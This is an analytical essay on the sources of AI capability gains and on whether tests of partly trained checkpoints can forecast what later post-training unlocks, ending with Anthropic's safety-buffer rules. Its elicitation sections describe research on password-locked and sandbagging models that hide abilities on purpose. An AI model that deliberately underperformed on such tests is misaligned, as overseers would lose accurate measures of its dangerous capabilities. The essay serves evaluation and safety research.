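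Some newer models reason better with fewer tokens. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, co-founder Greg Brockman called it a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" than GPT-5.4, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). The drop in tokens was larger in the coding tests described in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Astra scored two points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with a third of the tokens, so extra tokens cannot explain the gain. However, OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra, so a task at maximum effort cost about the same as before. If the price reflects the computation behind each token, which outsiders can't check, total inference compute per task may hardly have changed.

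### The trend since reasoning models appeared

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks at progress over the whole period, whereas the studies so far compare pairs of models. It uses four measures: a general index of benchmark results, METR's time horizons, an index built from mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. They compared the curves by repeatedly fitting them to the data up to a certain date and checking how well each one predicted the next six months.

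For three of the measures, two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at this kind of work. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so a moderate acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

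If ordinary models would have kept improving at their old rate, and reasoning models improve two to three times as fast, then the shift to reasoning models accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of the yearly progress since it happened, in addition to the initial jump. This is probably the upper end for AI in general, because the three measures that accelerated lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and RL works best. The comparison also can't separate the effects of RL from those of other changes in the same months, such as larger inference budgets. Other accelerating curves fitted some of the measures well too, so the two-to-threefold figure is approximate.

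### Several generations from one base model

If a company improves its product several times without pretraining a new model, it matters less whether we count pretraining or post-training first, because only post-training changed. OpenAI is the most prominent example. According to Kourabi and Patel, it used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so all of the improvement in its main models over 18 months came from post-training.

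This account comes from the analysts, not OpenAI, and other evidence only partly supports it. Ho and Berg thought it very possible that o3 came from GPT-4.1 instead. But The Next Web reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had not fully retrained a base model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which fits the claim that OpenAI's main products went a long time without a new base. OpenAI did train a larger model, GPT-4.5, during that time, but GPT-5 did not build on that scale.

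Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the likely reason. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New post-training methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, performance that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now takes $20 million and $2 million. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, even though its final training run very likely used less compute. This is fairly direct evidence that, in 2025, more post-training on a smaller model could beat a much larger pretraining run.

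Cursor, which makes a code editor, built Composer 1.5 by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, according to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The new version did better on Cursor's internal tests, especially on hard tasks. The consultancy Digital Applied adds that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model had. That would reverse the old ratio, in which pretraining used more, though the claim is second-hand.

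In *Composer 2.5*, Cursor reports that the model is a substantial improvement over Composer 2 and that both started from the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. However, Cursor continued pretraining on code before the RL stage of Composer 2, so RL may not account for all of these models' gains over Kimi.

*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar step at the coding company Cognition. SWE-1.6 uses the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5, but the team improved its RL method and made about 100 times more compute available. An unfinished checkpoint scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. It also tended to overthink and check its work too often, so part of the gain may have come from longer runs.

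All these cases show that companies can produce more than one generation of a product by post-training the same base model. They can't show what a new base model would have added. OpenAI was also not typical. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a good deal from larger pretraining runs in the same period. They believe Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it.

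### Gains in efficiency per year

Researchers can also measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance is falling. Estimates of this rate should be higher when they include post-training than when they cover only pretraining, and the difference might show how much post-training contributes.

An Epoch AI essay on software progress collects the main estimates. For pretraining, or mostly pretraining, it includes two papers by Ho and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). MIRI, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). That estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training.

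| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining | 3x | 1.5–64x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | mostly pretraining | 3x | 2–40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 6x | 2–50x |
| MIRI | pretraining and post-training | 16–60x | 2–200x (forecast for the next year) |
| Epoch AI essay | all training | 10x | 2–50x |

The 3x figure from 2024 covers 2012 to 2023, while MIRI's 16x figure covers a later and shorter period, so the roughly fivefold difference between them is not the yearly efficiency gain from post-training. MIRI's method also follows the model that reaches each level of performance with the least compute. Distillation from models that took more compute can make such models much better, and the usual accounts leave out the compute used for the original model. The Epoch AI essay classes MIRI's estimate as mostly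 about pretraining, because companies publish so little about the compute they use after pretraining. The only yearly figure the essay lists for post-training alone is 3x, from Anthropic's safety policy, which calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning.

Some critics doubt that a single yearly rate makes sense. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that RL and long reasoning do not belong on this scale, since they change what a model does instead of making the same training more efficient. It estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018 have brought less than a tenfold gain in total, apart from the Transformer design and one correction to how developers balanced model size and data. It attributes much of the rest to better data. Its author reports no experience of training language models, but small experiments also suggest that data mattered most.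 For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data brought a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better designs a 3.7-fold gain. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9x per year, which is lower than any central estimate in the table.

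With these numbers it is possible to make a very rough estimate of the overall share. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5. If pretraining became 3x more efficient each year, that adds a factor of 3^2.5 ≈ 16, so more compute and better methods together made pretraining up to 47 times more effective. Reasoning training and longer reasoning added a factor of about 10. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply:

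log 10 ÷ (log 47 + log 10) ≈ 37%

With Patel and Han's slower rate, the share rises to about 46%. Ho and Berg's range for Claude, from 1x to 100x, matters more because it puts the share anywhere from zero to about 54%. The 10x comes from mathematics and science tests, where reasoning helps most, so it overstates the share for AI in general. But the calculation also leaves out other improvements in post-training and most of the RL that came after the first reasoning models, which lowers the estimate. The result suggests that post-training and longer reasoning accounted for a large part of the progress by the autumn of 2025, though probably not nearly all of it.

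### Pretraining in 2026

Ord's analysis started from the view that growth in pretraining had stalled, but others thought it had only paused. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and would resume once the quick gains from reasoning levelled off. An estimate cited in Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 supports this view. It suggests that companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, post-training would catch up in eight months, and its growth would then be as expensive as any other growth in training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

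The best evidence that pretraining gains have resumed comes from data that OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI measured the log-perplexity, a form of the loss, of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same measurements as confirmation from inside a leading company that pretraining still produces gains.

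The slow period before 2026 also fits the claim that OpenAI kept using an old base model, although a nearly flat trend does not prove that the models shared their weights. The evidence for the change is strong, but it covers only OpenAI and one kind of text. OpenAI may also have put more code into its training data, in which case other skills would have improved less. The steeper trend covers only about nine months of releases.

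A lower loss does not translate directly into higher scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra improved more clearly in efficiency and computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, and took about 40 minutes per task. Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI credits Astra to combined work on pretraining, RL and alignment, and does not report how much each contributed to the gain.

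It may not be possible to divide the progress between pretraining and later training. Cursor's *Composer 2 technical report* found that lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of the RL that followed. This is the joint effect in the example of the four scores, where a better base model raises performance directly and also increases the gain from each round of RL. RL can therefore be a one-time boost on any given base model, as its critics argue, and still bring a new boost every time the base improves. A stronger pretraining checkpoint may also gain more from later training than a weaker one did, so developers can't assume that the gain will be the same as in the last generation.

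### Where the gains fall among the three gaps

Most of the gain these studies credit to RL arose in the post-training gap, during the developers' own training runs. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 and OpenAI trained its reasoning models, so each company could have tested its RL checkpoints along the way. The difficulty for these gains is choosing when and how to test.

Open models are an exception. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further after Moonshot had released the weights, so that work belongs to Moonshot's post-release gap. Cursor could test for new abilities during its own runs, but Moonshot could not have detected them with any test before the release. Companies other than the original developer can now do RL on this scale.

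Developers can improve a scaffold at any time. OpenAI updated the one in Codex on the day it released Astra, and says the new model and scaffold together complete a set of web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure measures speed, not ability, but an agent with a time limit can do more if it works faster.

Inference compute is the hardest to assign to one gap. During training, RL gives a model the ability to use long reasoning, but anyone running the model can later change how much it reasons. In Ord's figures for MATH level 5, a tester who held Claude 3.7 to the older model's answer length would have seen 6 of the 34 points. The other 28 required a higher token limit but no further training. The developer could have measured them during the run by testing each RL checkpoint at several token limits, up to the highest it was willing to pay for.

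The gain beyond that limit is unknown. The hacking agents that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. Epoch AI also points out in its reply to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, so an amount of reasoning that is too expensive to test during a training run may become affordable for ordinary users while the model is still in use.

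## Can tests on a checkpoint predict what later work will unlock?

The strongest reply to the argument against checkpoint tests is that even a large gain after a test need not prevent early warning, because the developer may be able to forecast it. If the developer could predict the later gain *g* to within an error of *e*, it could add *g* + *e* to the level *m* measured on the checkpoint, and act as soon as the total reached the dangerous level *D*.

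Developers could forecast what later work will unlock in two ways. They could do some of that work early, on a copy of the checkpoint, and test the copy. Or they could look for a signal in the unfinished model, such as its loss, that tracked the results of post-training in earlier models.

### Post-training a copy

Engineers can train a copy of a checkpoint without disturbing the main run. They fine-tune the copy on a set of examples, or give it a short round of RL, and then run the tests they plan to run on the finished model. If they repeat this at later checkpoints with the same examples and settings, the scores show what the model can do at each stage after a little post-training.

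*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model for mathematics and web search whose developers fine-tuned a copy of each successive checkpoint on the same examples. Results improved greatly once mid-training began, although scores on single benchmarks sometimes fell from one checkpoint to the next. The last copy went through the examples three times and the earlier ones only twice, so part of the final rise may come from the extra fine-tuning.

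Testing a checkpoint directly would take less work than fine-tuning it first, but it can rank checkpoints differently than testing after fine-tuning would. *No Second Run* (2026) compared the two rankings, using a correlation in which 1 would mean an exact match. The correlation was 0.80 for one group of 13 checkpoints and 0.44 for another group of 10. The second result could be chance because the group is so small.

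One reason is that some checkpoints learn faster than others. For most models in the study, the score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data *N*:

*s*(*N*) ≈ *s*(*N*₀) + *a* × log₁₀(*N* ÷ *N*₀)

*N*₀ is the smallest amount of fine-tuning data tested, and *a* is the number of points that each tenfold increase in data adds. Suppose checkpoint A scores 30 at *N*₀ and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while checkpoint B scores 26 and gains 8. With a hundred times the data, B leads by 42 to 38. A tester needs to fine-tune with at least two amounts of data to see that B improves faster. The study also found that scores depended on the test procedure, and recommends trying several procedures and taking the best result.

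Fine-tuning sometimes preserves the ranking of models. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested how well base models, including checkpoints of a model with 30 billion weights, could act as agents. Their order stayed the same after light fine-tuning with a single recipe. This result may look better because models that differ a lot are easier to rank than neighbouring checkpoints.

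Rehearsing the full post-training on many checkpoints takes a long time. Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days, so repeating it at ten checkpoints would take about 90 days, roughly twice as long as the main pretraining run. Shorter trials will usually bring out less capability than the full post-training does, so a copy that fails a test after a short trial might still pass after the full post-training.

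Checkpoints from the middle of a run are also at a disadvantage because they have missed the final phase, when developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a longer run did worse on general tests and mathematics than models that had completed full runs of those lengths. A developer can correct for this by giving a copy of the checkpoint its own short final phase before testing it.

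Scores are also noisy. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that task scores frequently reversed direction, even late in pretraining, and that combining several checkpoints from the same run reduced these reversals.

### RL on very early checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) examined how early in pretraining RL starts to work. They pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and applied RL directly to checkpoints along the way.

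After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the checkpoint solved about 2% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems on a single attempt, and RL raised this to about 18%. An unfamiliar answer format probably explains little of the difference, because the prompt in the pre-RL test included eight solved examples. From about 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone worked roughly as well on single attempts as ordinary fine-tuning followed by RL. A tester who tried RL on a copy of the 4-billion-token checkpoint would have found this ability when less than a tenth of pretraining was complete.

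Luck would have partly determined whether the tester found it. Each run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes the chance choices made in training. At checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds gave large gains and others gave none. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the team's blog post, reports the best of four seeds for the early checkpoints. The 18% is therefore what RL can achieve at that stage, and a single run might well fall short of it. The best result is the right figure for a safety test because anyone who wants the ability can also try several seeds.

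The failed runs were also hard to recognise. At 4 billion tokens, a good seed and a bad seed had almost identical rewards during training. On separate problems, the bad run's reward reached only 10%, which it got for answering in the right format. The run barely improved on GSM8K, and its pass@32 fell. If half of all seeds failed like this, one trial would miss the ability half the time, and four trials would all miss it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

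The method worked less well on harder problems. In the February blog post, RL added 5 to 10 percentage points on the competition problems in MATH but never matched fine-tuning on worked solutions. In the paper that followed in June, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining made the RL gains much larger. A model four times as big started from a higher score but gained no more from RL. Knowing only a model's size therefore does little to help a tester predict how it will respond to RL.

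Bansal and colleagues also found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. A tester could therefore get a signal of later performance by making many attempts with the checkpoint before RL, which takes less compute than running the RL.

### The chess study

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to predict the results of RL. It uses chess because software can check every move and even small models can learn to play. This made it possible to repeat the whole process, from pretraining to RL, many times.

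The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The largest runs used about 52 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned models to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing a move, as a kind of reasoning without words. Finally, they used RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. They ran this RL stage on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four sizes from 20 to 680 million weights.

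Over the range they tested, a simple formula described the scores well:

score ≈ *a*(*L*) + *b*(*N*, *T*) × log₁₀(*C* ÷ *C*₀)

*L* is the loss at the end of pretraining, *N* the number of weights, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C* the compute used for RL. The first term, *a*, is the score after a fixed reference amount of RL, *C*₀. The second term is the gain from further RL, with each tenfold increase in compute adding *b* points.

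Pretraining loss predicted the first term very well, with a rank correlation (ignoring the sign) of 0.93 when the reference amount of RL was small and 0.99 when it was 10,000 times larger. It predicted scores before RL less well. This is encouraging for early warning, because the score after a lot of RL is the one that matters for safety, and it was easier to predict.

The return on RL (*b*) rose with the number of pretraining tokens (*T*), with a correlation of 0.84 between *b* and log *T*. Larger models also improved slightly faster. Better-pretrained models scored higher at the reference point and gained more from each further increase in RL. A developer that expected the next generation to gain only as much from RL as the last one did would underestimate the gain.

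Shen and colleagues checked the formula by leaving out one run at a time, fitting the formula to the others and predicting the missing run. Their predictions were good when they supplied the missing run's actual pretraining loss.

They also looked at how RL changed individual moves, which bears on the dispute over whether RL creates abilities or reveals them. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it often raised correct moves that had a probability below 5% into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Pass@16 hardly rose in the larger models. The average score was predictable even though RL improved play in some positions and worsened it in others.

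A final experiment tested the pattern on mathematics. The team pretrained one language model with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and gave each a short final phase with a falling learning rate. The team then applied the same fine-tuning and RL to the checkpoints. Lower loss again predicted higher scores after RL, and models with more pretraining again improved faster.

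These strong correlations partly reflect the wide range of models tested. Pretraining compute in the chess study varied by a factor of up to 1,000, and ranking such different models is much easier than telling two neighbouring checkpoints apart. Every model also went through the same recipe, so the formula predicts what that recipe will add. Most of the RL runs stopped while scores were still rising, so Shen and colleagues could estimate the ceiling, the score that unlimited RL would reach, only for models with 20 million weights. A developer setting a safety buffer would most like to know that ceiling.

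### From small models to large ones

A developer could look further ahead by forecasting the loss first. *Meta Models* (2026) did so for the Marin Hero Run, a public training run of a model with about 535 billion weights. The researchers based the forecast on four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large one, and finalized it on 25 August 2026. For the next 14 checkpoints in the public log, the average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the project's own forecast. All 14 results fell within the forecast's 90% range.

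The next step, predicting ability after post-training from loss, has much less evidence behind it for large models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used many released models to estimate the best scores developers had reached after post-training at each level of pretraining compute. These scores rose steadily with compute, while the scores of base models often did not. This supports the idea that pretraining sets a predictable upper limit on scores after post-training.

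The gap between base models and the estimated upper level depended on the task. Base models were already close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and following instructions. A single figure for the later gain would therefore be wrong for most tasks. The estimated upper level reflects what developers have achieved so far, so a new method could raise it.

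Forecasts may not carry over between families of models either. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found in *OctoThinker Revisiting Mid Training* that two base models of equal size, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, behaved very differently under RL. They suspect the models' earlier training explains the difference. An outside tester who has only another company's results has a weaker basis for a forecast than a company that can fit a formula to its own small models.

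The reliability of a forecast also depends on the gap in training compute between the models tested and the model being predicted. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used smaller models to predict how often a larger base model would solve the problems in one benchmark. The forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the larger model's training compute, and unreliable below that.

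### Forecasting an ability that no model shows yet

All these methods are easier to use once a model succeeds at least occasionally, but for dangerous tasks, a developer would like a warning while every model still fails. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to provide such a warning for abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models improve.

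They described such an ability with a line that is flat at first and then bends upwards:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*L* is the pretraining loss, *B* is the score from guessing, and *E* is the loss at which the ability appears. When the team fine-tuned models on the task, the bend moved towards weaker models with a higher loss. More fine-tuning data, *D*, moved it further:

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

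The team estimated *k*, α and *C* from many fine-tuned copies of checkpoints. It then reduced *D* to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, and so forecast when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning.

The team fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights, all of which did little better than guessing, and checked its predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The formula predicted the bend accurately on all four benchmarks. The team then left out the later checkpoints to test how far ahead the formula could predict. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, it could predict the ability from models trained with about a quarter of the compute the ability requires, and the result on GSM8K was nearly the same. On the other two benchmarks, which test common sense and grammar, it needed models trained with about half of the required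 compute.

A forecast for a harder task has not been tested. Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights solved almost none of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve them would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large.

The fine-tuned copies may matter more for safety than the forecast. If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples enables a weak checkpoint to do a dangerous task, anyone who can fine-tune the model may already be able to use that ability, long before an ordinary prompt can elicit it.

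A fourfold increase in compute is also a short range for predictions compared with the gains that later work can bring. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and Epoch AI's central estimate for the first reasoning models was about tenfold. These figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Snell and colleagues note that predictions can reach 1,000 times further in compute once models have begun to succeed at a task. The method is weakest before those first successes, when a warning would be most valuable.

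*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes forecasts from smaller finished models and from partly trained checkpoints of the target run. It also includes advice on how to divide a fixed forecasting budget between model size and training tokens. The survey reports that Jones and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of queries to estimate how often a model would do something harmful across up to 1,000 times as many queries. Their method helps to predict rare behaviour in an existing model, but not what further training will add.

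### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model may have an ability for some time before normal prompts show it. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found a clear example in small image generators. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue one, which the models had never seen.

With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. The team then tried two other methods. One was to exaggerate the colour in the prompt, asking for a stronger blue than the model had seen in training. The other was to change the model's internal activity directly. Neither method worked before about 6,000 steps, but from then on both worked in all five runs.

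The gap was larger with photographs of faces. From about 500,000 training steps, changes to a model's internal activity could make it produce a woman with a hat, but an ordinary prompt still could not do so after 2 million steps. These are toy image models, and the delay in a language model could be much shorter or longer. Still, the result suggests that better elicitation can give an earlier warning without further training, if the tester finds the right method.

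Other researchers hide an ability on purpose to check whether a test recovers it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one group of problems also improved answers on other groups, so a tester might be able to fine-tune on easy tasks and learn something about harder ones. Poor demonstrations recovered less, however many there were. When good demonstrations were not available, RL often worked, as long as the model could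 already produce reasonable attempts and the team could recognise good answers.

Later work mostly supports these findings. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that a 2025 study, *The Elicitation Game*, also recovered hidden abilities by fine-tuning, while a simple method of changing internal activity failed. Their more elaborate version of that method matched fine-tuning on eleven models with up to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning is still the most common method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

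This is good evidence that a short trial on a copy can find an ability that is already complete. The researchers knew the ability was there because they had hidden it themselves. A checkpoint halfway through training may have only parts of an ability, and finding those parts does not show whether later training will put them together. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning does not reveal the gains from tools, scaffolds or very large training runs that teach new abilities.

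### An average score and a particular task

Average scores are easier to predict than success on any one task. The score on a 1,000-problem benchmark can rise smoothly even if each problem goes abruptly from never solved to always solved, because the changes happen at different times. A dangerous ability may depend on a few tasks that change this abruptly, and a developer needs to know about those.

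In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) measured how much harder the second kind of forecast is. Duan used two starting models with 1.5 billion weights each and 18 versions that various groups had post-trained from them. For competition problems that a starting model solved at least once but in fewer than 10% of attempts, Duan tried to predict where post-training would improve results most.

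The answer was not random. Separate post-training runs from the same starting model largely agreed about which problems improved, although the groups had used different methods. A perfect forecast could therefore have reached a correlation of 0.95 with the average gains for one starting model and 0.91 for the other. The best signal available before training reached only 0.52 and 0.45. Squaring the ratio gives the share of the predictable variation that the signal explained:

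(0.52 ÷ 0.95)² ≈ 30%

For the other starting model, the share was 24%. The best signal was the success rate of a larger related model. Other signals included the starting model's own success rate and the probability it gave to a correct solution. Combining the signals did not help. They explained more than half of the variation in final accuracy, because a problem's final accuracy depends partly on its starting accuracy. A developer that judges its forecasts by final scores may therefore overestimate how well it can predict gains.

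Another post-trained version of the same starting model predicted gains better than the best signal from the starting model in 17 of 18 cases. This favours post-training a copy over relying on signals from the untouched checkpoint, although Duan did not test copies of unfinished models. Results from a different starting model were much less useful. On problems that both starting models could sometimes solve, their gains had a correlation of only 0.25.

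*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how badly a forecast can fail for a single ability. Three small language models learned to perform each of two simple operations on strings of digits almost perfectly. They then had to combine the operations in problems with two to four steps. The table shows the percentage of problems they solved on a single attempt, before and after the same RL.

| Model | No combined examples: before | After RL | 100 combined examples: before | After RL |
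|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 6.4 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 47.6 | 54.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 31.1 |

Without combined examples, none of the three models solved any of the 150 test problems before RL, even with 64 attempts at each. After RL, two still scored zero, but the third, Gemma, solved almost half. The earlier test results could not have predicted which model would improve. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL, and those few successes were apparently enough for RL to build on.

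Testing the two operations separately would not have distinguished the three models, because all three had mastered both. In another version of the experiment, models used an operation correctly within some complete solutions but failed almost every time when Qu tested it alone. So if a model fails one step of a dangerous task when tested on that step alone, a tester can't safely conclude that the whole task is out of reach. Trying RL on a copy of Gemma would have revealed its ability, at least with these settings.

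The timing of an ability's appearance can also be uncertain. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained ten models of each size with different random seeds. The same ability appeared at different points in training, though earlier on average in larger models. A leading developer usually has one run of its largest model, so it can't measure this spread directly.

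Timing is more predictable for some abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* also examined five series of checkpoints from Pythia, a family of public models. In all five, the ability to copy a repeated sequence appeared after about 2.1 billion tokens of training. Halfway to that point, the models could hardly copy, but an internal precursor had already risen to about ten times its normal level. Researchers knew to look for this precursor because they had already studied in detail how models copy text. Nobody has found a comparable precursor for planning an attack on a network or designing a pathogen.

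### What a trial on a copy leaves out

In 2023, a trial on a copy would have included instruction training and the best prompts then available, but probably not the long RL runs that produced the first reasoning models a year later. Duan's results suggest that a forecast can stay accurate under moderate changes in training, since different groups' training runs improved performance on many of the same problems. They don't show that it would stay accurate with a new kind of training or a new tool.

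The experiments also concern tasks that software can score, such as mathematics, puzzles and multiple-choice questions. RL on a copy needs a grader that can score thousands of attempts. Software can do this for many hacking exercises by checking whether the agent found the flag. Grading is much harder for laboratory work, where an expert may need weeks to find out whether a plan would succeed, or for persuading people over several months. Fine-tuning needs no grader, but it requires good demonstrations, which nobody can write for a task that no human can do. If a model deliberately underperforms, even after fine-tuning, a forecast based on its test scores will be too low.

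The evidence also comes from fairly small models. The RL experiments on checkpoints used models with at most 4 billion weights, and Snell and colleagues checked their forecasts on models with up to 13 billion. Larger models may follow similar rules, as they do for loss, but they can also work as agents for hours and combine many skills. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a single task may be less effective in such cases.

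Developers could measure how well the method works at their own scale. A developer could take a stored checkpoint of a model it released two years ago, post-train a copy using only the techniques available then, and predict what the model would eventually do. It could then compare the prediction with what the model actually did in users' hands and with later scaffolds. Repeating this for several models and dangerous tasks would give an estimate of the error *e*. The estimate would cover only the kinds of improvement that have already happened, so the developer would still have to decide how much to add for techniques nobody has invented yet.

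## How do safety policies allow for gains that come later?

A company that plans to stop training based on a test result has to decide in advance how low a score should count as a warning. Anthropic set a numerical safety buffer for this in 2023 and dropped the number a year later. It has published each version of its policy since then, and they show in unusual detail how a company tries to allow for gains that nobody can yet measure.

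### Anthropic's rules in 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It placed its models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the level for early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

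Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 included abilities that a model did not yet show but could gain through extra work costing less than 1% of what its training cost, using the best fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts known at the time. Anthropic expected that anyone with the weights could remove a model's refusals within that limit, so teaching a model to refuse would not keep it below ASL-3.

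Anthropic promised to test for these abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, and Anthropic tracked it through measures such as the loss. A better scaffold does not change the loss, so this schedule alone would have missed some later gains. Anthropic also promised to test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

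A model could reach a dangerous level of capability between two tests, so Anthropic designed its tests to trigger before that level, aiming for a gap equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. It also promised to fine-tune unfinished models before testing them, and said it might use its full fine-tuning process at higher safety levels.

If Anthropic learned that its tests had been wrong and a released model could reach the trigger level, the policy required it to stop supplying new customers and check whether existing uses were dangerous. Anthropic expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

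### How much room a sixfold buffer leaves

Suppose that a model with effective compute *C* scores just below the level that triggers action. With a sixfold buffer, the dangerous level is at 6*C*. If training has multiplied effective compute by *s* since the test, then:

room for better elicitation = 6 ÷ *s*

The room left below the dangerous level is 6x right after the test, 3x once effective compute has doubled, and 1.5x just before the next test, at four times the compute. At that point, any enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain above 1.5 would take the model past the dangerous level before anyone tested it again.

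That is very little compared with published gains. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5x, and some had gains above 20x. To cover both a fourfold increase in training and a fivefold gain from elicitation, the buffer would have to be 20x. With a twentyfold gain, it would have to be 80x.

Anthropic explained that it had made the buffer larger than the interval so that training could continue safely while the tests ran. It had not set the 1.5x aside for elicitation, and if effective compute grew by another 20% during the tests, the room for elicitation would shrink to 1.25x.

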